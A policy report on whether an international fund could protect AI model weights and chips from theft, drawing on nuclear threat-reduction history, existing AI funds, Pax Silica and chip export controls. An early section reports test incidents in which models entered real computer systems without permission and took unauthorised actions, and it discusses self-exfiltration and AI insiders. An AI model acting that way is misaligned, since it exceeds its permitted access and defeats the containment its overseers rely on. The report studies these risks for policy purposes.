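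Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which they cannot then take back. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it. They propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, defends open release by arguing that the same systems help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a break-in in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

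Delangue's example shows a benefit that published bomb material would not have. The argument is stronger in the case of hacking, where defenders can run the model on their own software, than in biology, where a hospital can do little with a model that explains how to grow a virus.

### Models that act on their own

The intruders in the Hugging Face break-in were AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time.

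Anthropic had similar failures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems without permission. An outside firm had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the models access to the internet. On 4 August AISI reported another case from its own tests. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

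Anthropic and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking in order to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often a model in ordinary use would break into something, but better evidence that organisations with strong reasons to contain a model can fail to do so. They were also break-ins, not cases of a model copying its own weights to an outside machine, a danger that *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists alongside theft by people.

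An AI developer has to watch what its models do inside its own network, as well as what people do. Guards at a uranium store can concentrate on people, because uranium stays where it is until somebody moves it. Even a pathogen that escapes does not try to escape. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)", with a target date of January 2027.

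## Money already pooled for AI, and what it buys

Developers such as Anthropic pay to protect their own models. Governments, companies and charities have begun to pool money for AI, but for other purposes, such as research, computing in poor countries, and mines and factories for the chip industry. No pooled fund to protect model weights or chips from theft appears to exist, although governments could be helping companies without publicising it.

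| Arrangement | What it is for | Sum | Who gives | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership technology pilot | Weapons risks from new technologies, and uses for them | No published budget | Members, separately | Each donor, for its own money | 18 months from spring 2026 |
| Global Fund for AI | Basic computing, data and skills in the poorest countries | $1 billion to $3 billion | Governments and charities, voluntarily | A committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients | Proposed in July 2025 |
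| Alignment Project | Research on keeping AI systems under control | £15 million at launch | Governments, companies and charities | Britain's AI Security Institute runs it | Launched in July 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Research on testing advanced models | Over $10 million at launch | Four developers and several philanthropists | The Frontier Model Forum runs it | Launched in October 2023 |
| Pax Silica Fund | Minerals, factories and trade routes for chips | $250 million | United States | US State Department | Announced in March 2026, amount spent unclear |
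| Pax Silica investment consortium | The same, as commercial investments | Target of $1 trillion or $4 trillion | State investment funds and private investors | The United States would administer it | Announced in March 2026 |

### Weapons risks that AI could make worse

The Global Partnership's mandate already covers some of the danger from AI. Its seventh principle, which dates from 2025, commits members to reducing weapons threats from "emerging disruptive technologies". In it, members mention AI by name only as a tool for their own work, and they do not promise to help states that lack the means to act. A member could pay to protect a foreign company's model under this principle if the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Paying to protect a model that was only good at hacking would be harder to justify.

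Canada paid for a workshop to find out what the members could usefully do. A Government of Canada record from March 2025 lists a contribution to Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy conferences. Weapons specialists met people from technology companies and universities there from 2 to 4 June. According to Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), governments had long recognised the threats but had developed few effective projects to address them. Existing projects were largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc".

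One of the workshop's example projects used a shared digital ledger to simplify the declarations countries make when they trade chemicals with both civilian and military uses. In another, Interpol used machine learning to get early warning of biological threats. Both projects apply new technology to older dangers rather than protecting AI systems.

The workshop's most immediate recommendations were to watch for new technologies, agree on a way to assess their risks, write simple rules for responsible use and look into drones. A second list, of "other opportunities", included testing and monitoring AI models to see whether they could help with CBRN weapons. Participants worried less about the leading AI companies, which already build safeguards into their models, than about start-ups that may not realise their products could help a weapon-maker. No recommendation covered protecting model weights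 or chips from theft. Wilton Park presents this as a rapporteur's summary, so it doesn't bind any government.

The technology strategy that members adopted in 2025 covers 3D printing, drones and gene editing as well as AI. The main activity so far is a pilot, which the Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* describes as having three parts:

1. Officials and technologists agree on a common vocabulary.
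2. They look for the most important risks and opportunities, partly by working through imagined scenarios.
3. In short "sprints", they develop ideas for pilot projects that could improve how members prevent, detect or respond to CBRN threats.

The pilot was due to start in spring 2026 and so should end around autumn 2027. The published description gives no budget. If the sprints produce a good idea, a member will presumably have to adopt and pay for it, as with any other Partnership project.

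The same sub-working group also deals with disinformation, for which funding is easier to identify. The Government of Canada's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction-related Disinformation* records C$5 million for a second phase of this work, from January 2026 to March 2028. Canada had specific work to continue from the first phase, whereas the technology group is still deciding what to build. Davenport mentions no projects aimed at AI in her account of the 344 that members reported for 2025. The closest she mentions are projects to find cyber weaknesses in new technologies such as small modular reactors.

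### Access and capacity

The largest proposals for public money would help poor countries use AI. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund that would give every country a minimum ability to use and adapt the technology. The Secretary-General's 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, set out how the fund might work.

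The fund would be a trust fund with a planned end date, beginning with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would pay for basic computing, local data sets, training and national planning in countries that have almost none of these. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Independent experts would assess each proposal, and a steering committee of donors, recipients, UN bodies and others would guide decisions.

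All contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion that way would take between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. The United Nations cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other countries imposed that charge by law, while a technology company could decline to donate.

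A better-tested idea comes from vaccine funding. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds that are repaid from those pledges. The vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once, which nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. Something similar could give an AI fund a large sum early, if donors were willing to commit their successors to paying.

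The Secretary-General also proposed a platform on which funders would share their plans while each kept control of its own money. This closely resembles how the Global Partnership coordinates spending, including how it matches projects with donors. The platform would be useful with or without a fund, because several bodies have announced large sums for AI in poor countries without making clear where the money would come from.

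Governments, charities and companies launched Current AI at the 2025 AI summit in Paris with an initial endowment of $400 million, according to *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026). Current AI supports public data sets and open-source tools, which are meant for anyone to use and so don't need to be guarded against copying. Countries that the UN fund helped would mostly adapt existing models and would have few secrets of their own to steal. The UN plan includes secure data storage among the basics every country needs, but this is a small part of the plan.

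Velasco and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Oxford University, wanted to know how to design a fund of this kind. They compared nine existing ones, including Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the Green Climate Fund. They deliberately chose funds that work in different fields, on the reasoning that a feature that works in all of them might also work for AI. They arrived at five principles:

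- **Governance.** Independent experts review proposals, and no contributor has more than 20% of the votes.
- **Predictable money.** Donors refill the fund every three to five years, and it keeps enough in reserve for 12 months of planned spending.
- **Measurement.** The fund tracks a few clear indicators and changes them if they prove unhelpful.
- **Local ownership.** Each recipient country writes its own investment plan, and outside money speeds up that plan without replacing the country's own spending.
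- **Integrity.** The fund reports its finances in real time, carries out random audits and protects whistleblowers.

Velasco and colleagues call these patterns hypotheses, because governments have funded AI capacity in poor countries for too short a time to show which methods work. Comparing nine flagship funds also reveals little about failed funds, which may have had many of the same features.

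Experience with threat reduction raises doubts about two of the principles. The United States made more than half of the Global Partnership's early pledges, and Congress would have been unlikely to accept a 20% cap on the US share of votes. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund has about twice the recommended reserve, but some of its priorities still lack money because donors earmark their contributions.

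### Research

Two smaller pools pay for research on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's partners include Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. It gives researchers grants and computing time to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers, largely to develop better tests of what advanced models can do.

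Both pools could help with security. Better tests could show a developer which of its models most need protection, and alignment research might make a model less likely to break out of the network it runs on. But neither pool pays for guards, locked-down servers or checks on staff. Research is easier for competitors to fund together than these protections, because they can all read the results and none has to show the others its defences.

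### Supply chains

The largest sums belong to Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the minerals, energy and chips that AI depends on. Here "secure" mostly means safe from disruption or pressure by a rival, above all China, which restricted exports of rare earth minerals in 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration that December. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

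On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended, "working with Congress", to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund, as LatestLY reported. The money would support mining, processing, infrastructure and factories. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, also presented a consortium of much larger investors, including the Japanese company SoftBank and the state-owned Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi.

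Reports differ on how much the consortium hopes to invest. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* gives $4 trillion, while Rai's *GCC wealth funds, SoftBank and Temasek part of US investment consortium* gives $1 trillion, although both rely on the New York Times. Asia Business Daily's *US Launches $1 Trillion 'Pax Silica' Fund... Semiconductor Alliance to Counter China* also gives a total of over $1 trillion. The lower figure may come from the assets that the three founding investors already manage, which Helberg put at more than $1 trillion.

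Four trillion dollars would be two and a half times the world's foreign direct investment in the previous year. The American contribution would be 0.00625% of that four trillion. The investors expect a return, so even with the lower target this would not be the burden-sharing the G8 agreed in 2002. Helberg spoke of putting money where it was "commercially viable". A mineral processing plant can meet that test, but preventing a theft earns investors no return. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written before the initiative's first anniversary, noted that it had yet to announce any clear and practical public-private partnerships.

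It is also unclear how much of the $250 million is available. Bureaucracy Times, a small American news site, could not establish how much Congress had approved or the State Department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Some of the money may not be new, since the department says the Pax Silica Fund includes money that Congress had provided for an existing technology security fund.

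Pax Silica could even increase the number of sites that need protection. The State Department has tested a service that helps member governments buy American AI chips faster. Every new data centre that results will need its own guards and staff checks, and none of the fund is set aside for these.

### Tracking chips in transit

The closest this money comes to chip security is a project to track cargo. American officials committed $50 million in foreign aid at a summit in Washington in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership to Build Resilient Tech Supply Chain* (2026). In August the State Department invited bids for a project of up to $50 million, probably using the same money.

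The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* describes a system that would start in Panama and later spread to other countries. It would work roughly like this:

1. Shippers submit their customs forms and cargo lists, and software looks for inconsistencies.
2. AI models compare X-ray images and photographs of the goods with what the shipper declared. They might notice, for example, that a box is too heavy for its supposed contents.
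3. Each handover adds an entry to a digitally signed log, which nobody can later alter unnoticed.
4. Shippers with a good record go through customs faster.

This could make it harder to smuggle chips by mislabelling them or sending them to a different buyer. In threat reduction terms, it combines counting with border control. But the log covers only the journey from a freight facility to the destination port. The department also hopes to connect the system to the goods' final destination, though it gives much less detail about that part. Without that connection, the system would not detect chips being stolen from a data centre or resold after delivery. Customs checks also cannot prevent the theft of model weights.

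The project works internationally, but the United States controls it. Only American companies, charities and universities could apply. The U.S. Department of State must approve every foreign participant, and it reviews each stage before the next begins. The department gives five extra points to a bid that brings in at least $25,000 from elsewhere, and larger contributions earn no more. The $25,000 is 0.05% of the maximum grant, so applicants have little reason to look for a large co-funder. Yet the department wants others to pay for the system once the pilot ends, normally after two years.

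Applications closed on 20 August, and work was supposed to start on 30 September. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had received a grant.

Two days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. Some of these countries have leading developers or large data centres, so they could use that group to discuss paying for protection against theft. The declaration left open how the governments would carry out their commitments. China, whose developers also hold powerful models, has not signed it.

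## Whether the funding model would work for AI assets

Nobody appears to have published a full case for an international fund to protect AI assets. Writers on AI security have supplied parts of one, and the history of threat reduction supplies the rest. Together they give an argument with six premises:

1. Some holders of dangerous AI assets guard them badly because they lack money.
2. Those holders would let outsiders in to help.
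3. Donors can specify the protection and check it without learning secrets.
4. Securing these holders lowers the total risk.
5. The protection lasts, even though the technology changes quickly.
6. Donors do not fear that they are strengthening a rival.

All six were roughly true of Russian uranium in the early 1990s. In AI, most holders fail at least one.

### Whether the holders lack money

Better protection for model weights would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Private firms have a reason to spend too little on it because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the market doesn't reward them for benefits that go to everyone else. The paper suggests that governments share the cost, promise to buy secure services or build facilities for several developers to use.

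But the companies with the most dangerous models are among the best able to pay. The safety report puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a US government centre for testing advanced models, with its own high-security computing, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The comparison is rough because a developer has far more machines to protect than such a centre would. Still, a company that can spend that much on one model has far more money available for security than a Russian institute that could not pay its guards.

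These companies lack both a motive and certain powers that only a state has, such as counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. Their own governments can supply both without foreign donors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of this kind for the United States, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. University laboratories, small start-ups and companies going out of business are more likely to be short of money.

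### Whether they would let outsiders in

Developers already discuss their defences with some outsiders. More than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, are helping to write a plan for RAND's highest security level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the US National Security Agency extend its voluntary partnerships with industry to AI developers and data centres, to help them detect attacks.

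Both arrangements are mainly between American companies and American institutions. Foreign inspectors have met more resistance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control for much of the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much confidential information to protect as drug companies do.

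At Kananaskis, donors got access to Russian sites in return for a promise of up to $20 billion. A grant of a few million dollars doesn't give a donor that kind of leverage over a company worth hundreds of billions, though it might over a university. A donor could instead leave the inspection to the recipient's own government, but the donor would then depend on that government's word, much as Canada's evaluators depended on Russian officials when they could not enter the sites.

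### Whether donors can check the protection without learning secrets

A donor needs a written standard to specify the protection it is buying. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of such a standard for RAND's highest security level, so specifying the protection is becoming easier.

Checking how chips are used is harder. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it was computing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting an AI system inside the facility to read the code and commands and report only whether the site is staying within its declared limits. They call this idea speculative.

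Both methods check what the chips are doing, but neither would reveal whether a dishonest employee could copy the weights onto a laptop. To find that out, an inspector has to learn how the network is laid out and who holds which passwords, and a thief could use a record of that information.

Experience with nuclear weapons suggests keeping the equipment simple. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this was possible because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation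 and a high degree of trust. A donor to an AI laboratory would probably do best to buy ordinary security equipment that reveals nothing about the model it protects, and to ask an assessor only whether the site had passed.

### What one open copy does to the risk

The formula for thefts from weapons sites also works for model weights. P is now the chance that a dangerous ability gets out within a year, and each *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that one holder loses a model with that ability. Suppose three companies hold such models, with risks of 5%, 5% and 20%. The chance that the ability gets out is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80), or about 28%. A donor that halves the risk at the worst-guarded company lowers the overall chance to about 19%.

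If a fourth developer publishes an equally capable model, anyone can download it, so its *p* is 1 and its term in the product, 1 − *p*, is 0. The whole product is then 0 and P is 1, even if the donor makes theft from the other three companies impossible. Assuming that thieves look for the weakest site gives the same result, because the published model is now the weakest site.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, reach a similar conclusion about DeepSeek's open model without using a formula. They argue that once people can run a capable model on their own machines, nobody can detect misuse or verify what the model is for, so controls based on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough.

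Protection is still useful until an open equivalent appears, and it is more useful the longer that takes. Suppose a company has a 20% yearly chance of theft and an open equivalent arrives after six months. Thieves would then have the ability an average of about ten days before everyone else, counting the likely outcome in which nobody steals anything. Halving the yearly risk would cut that average to about five days. If the open equivalent took five years to appear, halving the risk would cut the average head start from about two years to a little over one.

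These risk figures are hypothetical, since the safety report listed no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Even a short head start could be disastrous if the thief used it well, and the same security would also protect the company's next model. Still, the calculation suggests that donors should favour assets that nobody else is about to publish. These might include a specialised biological model or an unpublished set of virus data, but a general language model rarely qualifies for long.

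### Whether the protection lasts

A secure building stays useful for longer than any AI model it houses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on work that takes years to plan, such as building facilities, buying hardware and developing an organisation's skills. Its developers want the highest level of protection to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and they say this work has to start now because nobody can add these features at short notice.

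Those lead times are a problem for a donor fund. A building that takes three years to finish will not protect today's models while they are still dangerous. Negotiation can also take years. The legal terms for the clean-up in northern Russia took more than four years to agree, and at the recent pace open-weight models would overtake any given closed model in a fraction of that time. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less well-resourced attackers, so a defence that keeps out criminals this year may not do so in two years.

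Donors can reduce the problem by paying for equipment and training that do not depend on the particular model. A secure server protects whatever weights its owner puts on it, and a trained administrator can install new defences as they come out. But somebody has to keep paying the administrator, because computer security needs constant updating, unlike Russian fences, which needed only occasional repairs. A fund that paid only for equipment would probably leave out most of the cost.

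### Whether donors would fear helping a rival

The United States shared its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to securing Chinese AI chips, and cite Nunn-Lugar as a precedent.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts the comparison but warns that sharing safety techniques, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials refused to give Pakistan the same locks out of a similar fear, that it would then keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Some AI safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a test of how well a model hacks can help train it to hack better. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these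 techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

Protection against theft also has a drawback for donors, since it keeps out their own spies. This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect the United States and China to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They favour an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. If a fund raised a Chinese laboratory to RAND's highest security level, it would weaken the threat their strategy depends on. Securing laboratories seems compatible with that strategy only if the protection is good enough to stop terrorists but not states, which is the level they recommend.

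Relations between governments may decide the matter regardless of these arguments. Ten years ago the United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this area, according to NTI, an American non-profit. Experts from the two countries did meet at the centre in July 2026. But if the two governments cannot keep cooperating on nuclear security, they are unlikely to start cooperating on the security of AI model weights.

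Some cooperation carries less risk. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the two governments' talks to exchanging technical practices, excluding export controls and access to American models. Neither proposal involves one side paying for the other's security.

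### Six possible recipients

Nobody has tried a fund of this kind, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the six premises.

| Holder | Which premise fails | What a fund could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rich frontier company | It does not lack money | Very little that its own government could not do better |
| University biology laboratory with a hazardous model | None, if the model is unpublished and nobody is about to match it | Pay for secure storage and someone to run it |
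| Poorer state with a large chip cluster | The owner of the chips does not lack money | Train the state's inspectors |
| Bankrupt AI company | Usually, securing it does not lower the total risk, because open models are as good | Guard the exceptions until a court decides who gets them |
| Open-weight release | Guarding other copies does not lower the total risk | Nothing for the weights |
| Rival power's laboratory | It can pay, it would refuse access, and donors would fear helping it | Publish standards that it can use |

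Of the places that hold AI assets, university laboratories are most like the laboratories that biosecurity donors already help. A university team might have trained a model to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity, and stored the weights on a departmental server where former students still have working passwords. A small grant could pay to move the weights to a separate machine, restrict downloads and employ an administrator for several years. An assessor could check all this without learning any virology. Global Partnership members could probably fund the work under their existing principle on emerging technologies, since the danger is biological.

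The main obstacle is that academics want to publish. If an academic team posts a model's weights online after receiving a grant to secure them, the donor has paid to guard something that anyone can download. If the team had always meant to keep the weights private, it might have found a cheap way to protect them without help. It is also unclear how many such models exist, or how many are dangerous enough to justify the effort.

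In the third case, a poorer country has cheap electricity and a large data centre owned by a foreign company. The company can pay for its own guards, but the state may have no engineers who can count the chips or ask who is renting them. A donor could train engineers to do this, much as donors have trained customs officers to use radiation detectors.

A donor could also offer the country computing power or access to models in return for meeting safety standards. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) think such offers could draw more countries into international agreements. They also warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities, and that powerful states may use the benefits to pressure weaker ones. A government that depends on one foreign supplier for its chips may not feel free to refuse an inspection.

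### The bankrupt company

The closest parallel to the Soviet Union in 1991 is an AI company that runs out of money. It stops paying its staff, loses the people who ran its security to other jobs, and puts its most valuable assets up for sale. American courts have little experience of such cases. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* describes the liquidation of Builder.ai's parent company in Delaware as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. Builder.ai sold a service for making apps, and nothing suggests that it held anything dangerous.

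Law firms writing about such cases focus on who owns the assets and what they are worth. US law puts nearly everything a bankrupt company owns into an "estate" from which creditors get paid. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that this rule is hard to apply to an AI system, which may combine the company's own code with data, weights and services that belong to others. Baker Donelson adds that some of these assets may be impossible to transfer without consent or official clearance. Spencer Fane points to intellectual property questions that neither Congress nor the courts have answered. These disputes could take months, during which the weights would have to be kept somewhere. None of the three firms discusses who would guard them. The claim that the guarding would lapse is an inference from what happened in Russia.

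A fund could help where regulation cannot, because a bankrupt AI company cannot pay for compliance or be deterred by a fine. Someone would have to copy the model weights to a secure machine, wipe them from the other machines, and hold the copy until the court chose an acceptable buyer. That might take a few engineers a few weeks. Donors would not need to negotiate access to a military site, since the court or its trustee could let the engineers in.

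Securing a failed AI company's assets differs from securing Soviet nuclear material after 1991 in two ways. Removing uranium from the plant in Kazakhstan left none there, but engineers can wipe a company's servers without knowing whether a departing employee kept a copy. A failed company has also often fallen behind its competitors, so anyone who wanted its language model could probably download a better one. The fund would be useful mainly when a specialised company failed, such as one that designed proteins, or when a leading developer collapsed financially while its models were still ahead.

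Creditors could exploit a fund willing to buy dangerous weights, because the more frightening the model sounded, the more they could ask for it. To avoid this, the fund could pay to guard the weights but never to buy them. Governments can block a sale to a dangerous buyer by law.

### The rival's laboratory

China has rich developers and would have no financial reason to let donors in. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if Washington treats AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible way to exclude China. Beijing would be even more suspicious of a grant that came with inspectors.

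Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose removing the rivalry between the two countries rather than working around it. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so either country could share its best one and leave both equally strong. But neither would trust the other to do so. Goldstein and Salib therefore suggest that the two governments jointly fund the world's leading laboratory, staff it with researchers from both countries and divide the computing power for running its models roughly equally.

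A joint laboratory run by Washington and Beijing would remove the fear of strengthening a rival, because both would gain at the same rate. But each government would still have to trust the other not to run a better laboratory in secret. A joint laboratory would also require far more cooperation than a security fund, and if the two governments were ready for that, they could agree on guarding model weights without one.

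### Making companies pay

When the holder of an AI asset is rich, requiring it to secure the asset costs taxpayers less than giving it a grant. Belfield notes that governments could require developers to report how they protect their model weights, and that this requirement could develop into binding standards as models become more dangerous. Governments could also bar companies that don't comply from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

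Someone has to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a leading developer's framework that relies on private assessors. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. It also argues that the other duties would have little effect unless companies were liable for severe harm.

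Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI developers and users, with a higher rate for products that add more to CBRN risk. Governments would spend the revenue on preventing proliferation, and a developer could reduce its tax by contributing money or tools to the same work. The advantage is that the money would come from those who create the danger. But governments would need a common way to measure the risk of each model, which Pan and Cheng acknowledge does not yet exist. Governments would also struggle to tax a model that people can download for free and run on their own computers.

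Regulation works much better than a fund for securing a frontier company's AI assets. It does less for a university that can't afford to comply, and nothing for a company that has already gone bankrupt. A country's regulations also apply only within its borders.

### Conditions on chips

A government that controls chip exports can require buyers abroad to guard the chips and report where they are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, supports an American bill that would require chips to verify their location. It cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. It also says that the US export control bureau lacks the resources to stop smuggling. If these claims are right, export rules alone are not enough, and funding inspectors would make them more effective.

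The US government can use the same powers against a domestic model. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), it took a frontier model offline in the summer of 2026 under its export control authority and then negotiated the model's return. A donor could not act that quickly or impose such an unwelcome measure.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would turn export controls into a bargain. Countries that make and sell advanced chips would export large quantities only to countries that met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. He sees four stages:

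1. Each chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from as few as six companies would be enough to begin.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for passing the chip on properly, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as location checks.
4. Suppliers withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The agreement would prevent what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that attract AI companies with lax rules. Its main advantage over a fund is that the reward has to be renewed. A country needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, whereas a donor loses its influence once it has paid for a fence. The technology ages quickly, which shortens the useful life of most security grants but strengthens this agreement.

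Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling and attempts to do without the restricted chips, would divide countries into those allowed to have the chips and those that aren't, and might seem hostile to China. He replies that existing export controls already have these drawbacks, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* puts more weight on the risk that a club of advanced states would worsen global inequality. Funding could ease that complaint, for example by helping countries that want to comply but have no qualified inspectors. A rule that offered such help would be easier to defend than one that only excluded countries.

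The agreement would not secure a model that someone had already stolen, because ordinary rented or older chips can often run it.

### Gathering chips at monitored sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition to find the world's AI chips, move them to monitored facilities and check how their owners use them. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about four times as many operations to train.

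Their aim is to prevent superintelligence rather than theft, but fewer sites would also be easier to guard, just as uranium was easier to guard once it had been moved to fewer stores. A halt would also make protection useful for longer, because a secret worth guarding for six months today could be worth guarding for years if nobody trained better models.

The plan from Scher and colleagues would require very large sacrifices. They accept that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information during verification, and that the political will for it does not exist. Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because both countries would lose the economic and medical benefits along with the weapons. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence could cause human extinction may find these sacrifices acceptable, but they are out of proportion if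 the aim is to stop thieves from copying weights.

### Paying for defences

Money spent on defences still helps after a dangerous model is public. Zelikow (2024) urged the United States and its partners to prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models. Against hacking, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government help companies find and repair their most serious flaws, and that Congress pay for work in especially vulnerable sectors.

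Defensive work, such as repairing hospital software, is a better use of public money than guarding an ordinary language model that open developers will match within months. Fixing a software flaw makes a hospital safer from every attacker who relied on it, whichever model they use. The work requires no access to secret laboratories. Its benefits go mostly to the country that pays, so governments have less reason to wait for others.

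Keeping a dangerous model private gives people time to build defences, and biological defences need the most time. Spending on guarding models and data therefore works best alongside spending on defences, with the larger share going to defences against hacking and more of the guarding reserved for biological models and data.

### The fund that remains

A small fund still has a use after these tests. No government has proposed one in this form, and its design is inferred from the cases above and the record of threat reduction.

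The fund would have three kinds of recipient. University and public laboratories could apply if they held unpublished biological models or data that might help someone cause mass harm. Courts and trustees could ask the fund to guard a failed company's dangerous model weights. Regulators in poorer countries with large data centres could get training and equipment for inspections. The fund would not give grants to rich developers or rival powers' laboratories, or pay anyone to guard weights that people can already download.

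The fund would buy secure servers and access controls for laboratories and pay for an administrator for several years. A shared facility might be cheaper than equipping each laboratory, although a thief who broke into it could steal from all of them. The fund would also keep a team of engineers on call for bankruptcies. It could pay for research on verification and publish the results so countries outside the fund could use them. The Institute for Progress has recommended that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together.

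Each grant to protect a model or data would come with conditions:

- Independent experts find that no open equivalent exists and that none is likely within a year. In an emergency, engineers can secure the asset first and the experts can decide afterwards whether to keep paying.
- The recipient lists its copies, deletes those it does not need, and agrees not to publish the asset while the grant lasts.
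- An assessor whom both sides accept tests the protection and tells the donors only whether it meets the agreed standard.
- The fund reviews the grant every six months and stops paying if someone publishes an equivalent.
- The recipient or its government shows how it will pay for upkeep after the grant ends.

The terms for inspectors would also have to cover tax, liability and access, as they did in Russia. Members could write a standard contract before the first emergency, because there would be no time to negotiate one during a bankruptcy.

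Its members could come from the countries that already have government bodies for testing AI. Belfield's 2024 list of the international network of these bodies included Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the EU's AI office and all G7 countries. The G7 countries already coordinate threat reduction through the Global Partnership, so they could start there without a new treaty. Chinese experts could help write the published standards without China having to join or open its laboratories.

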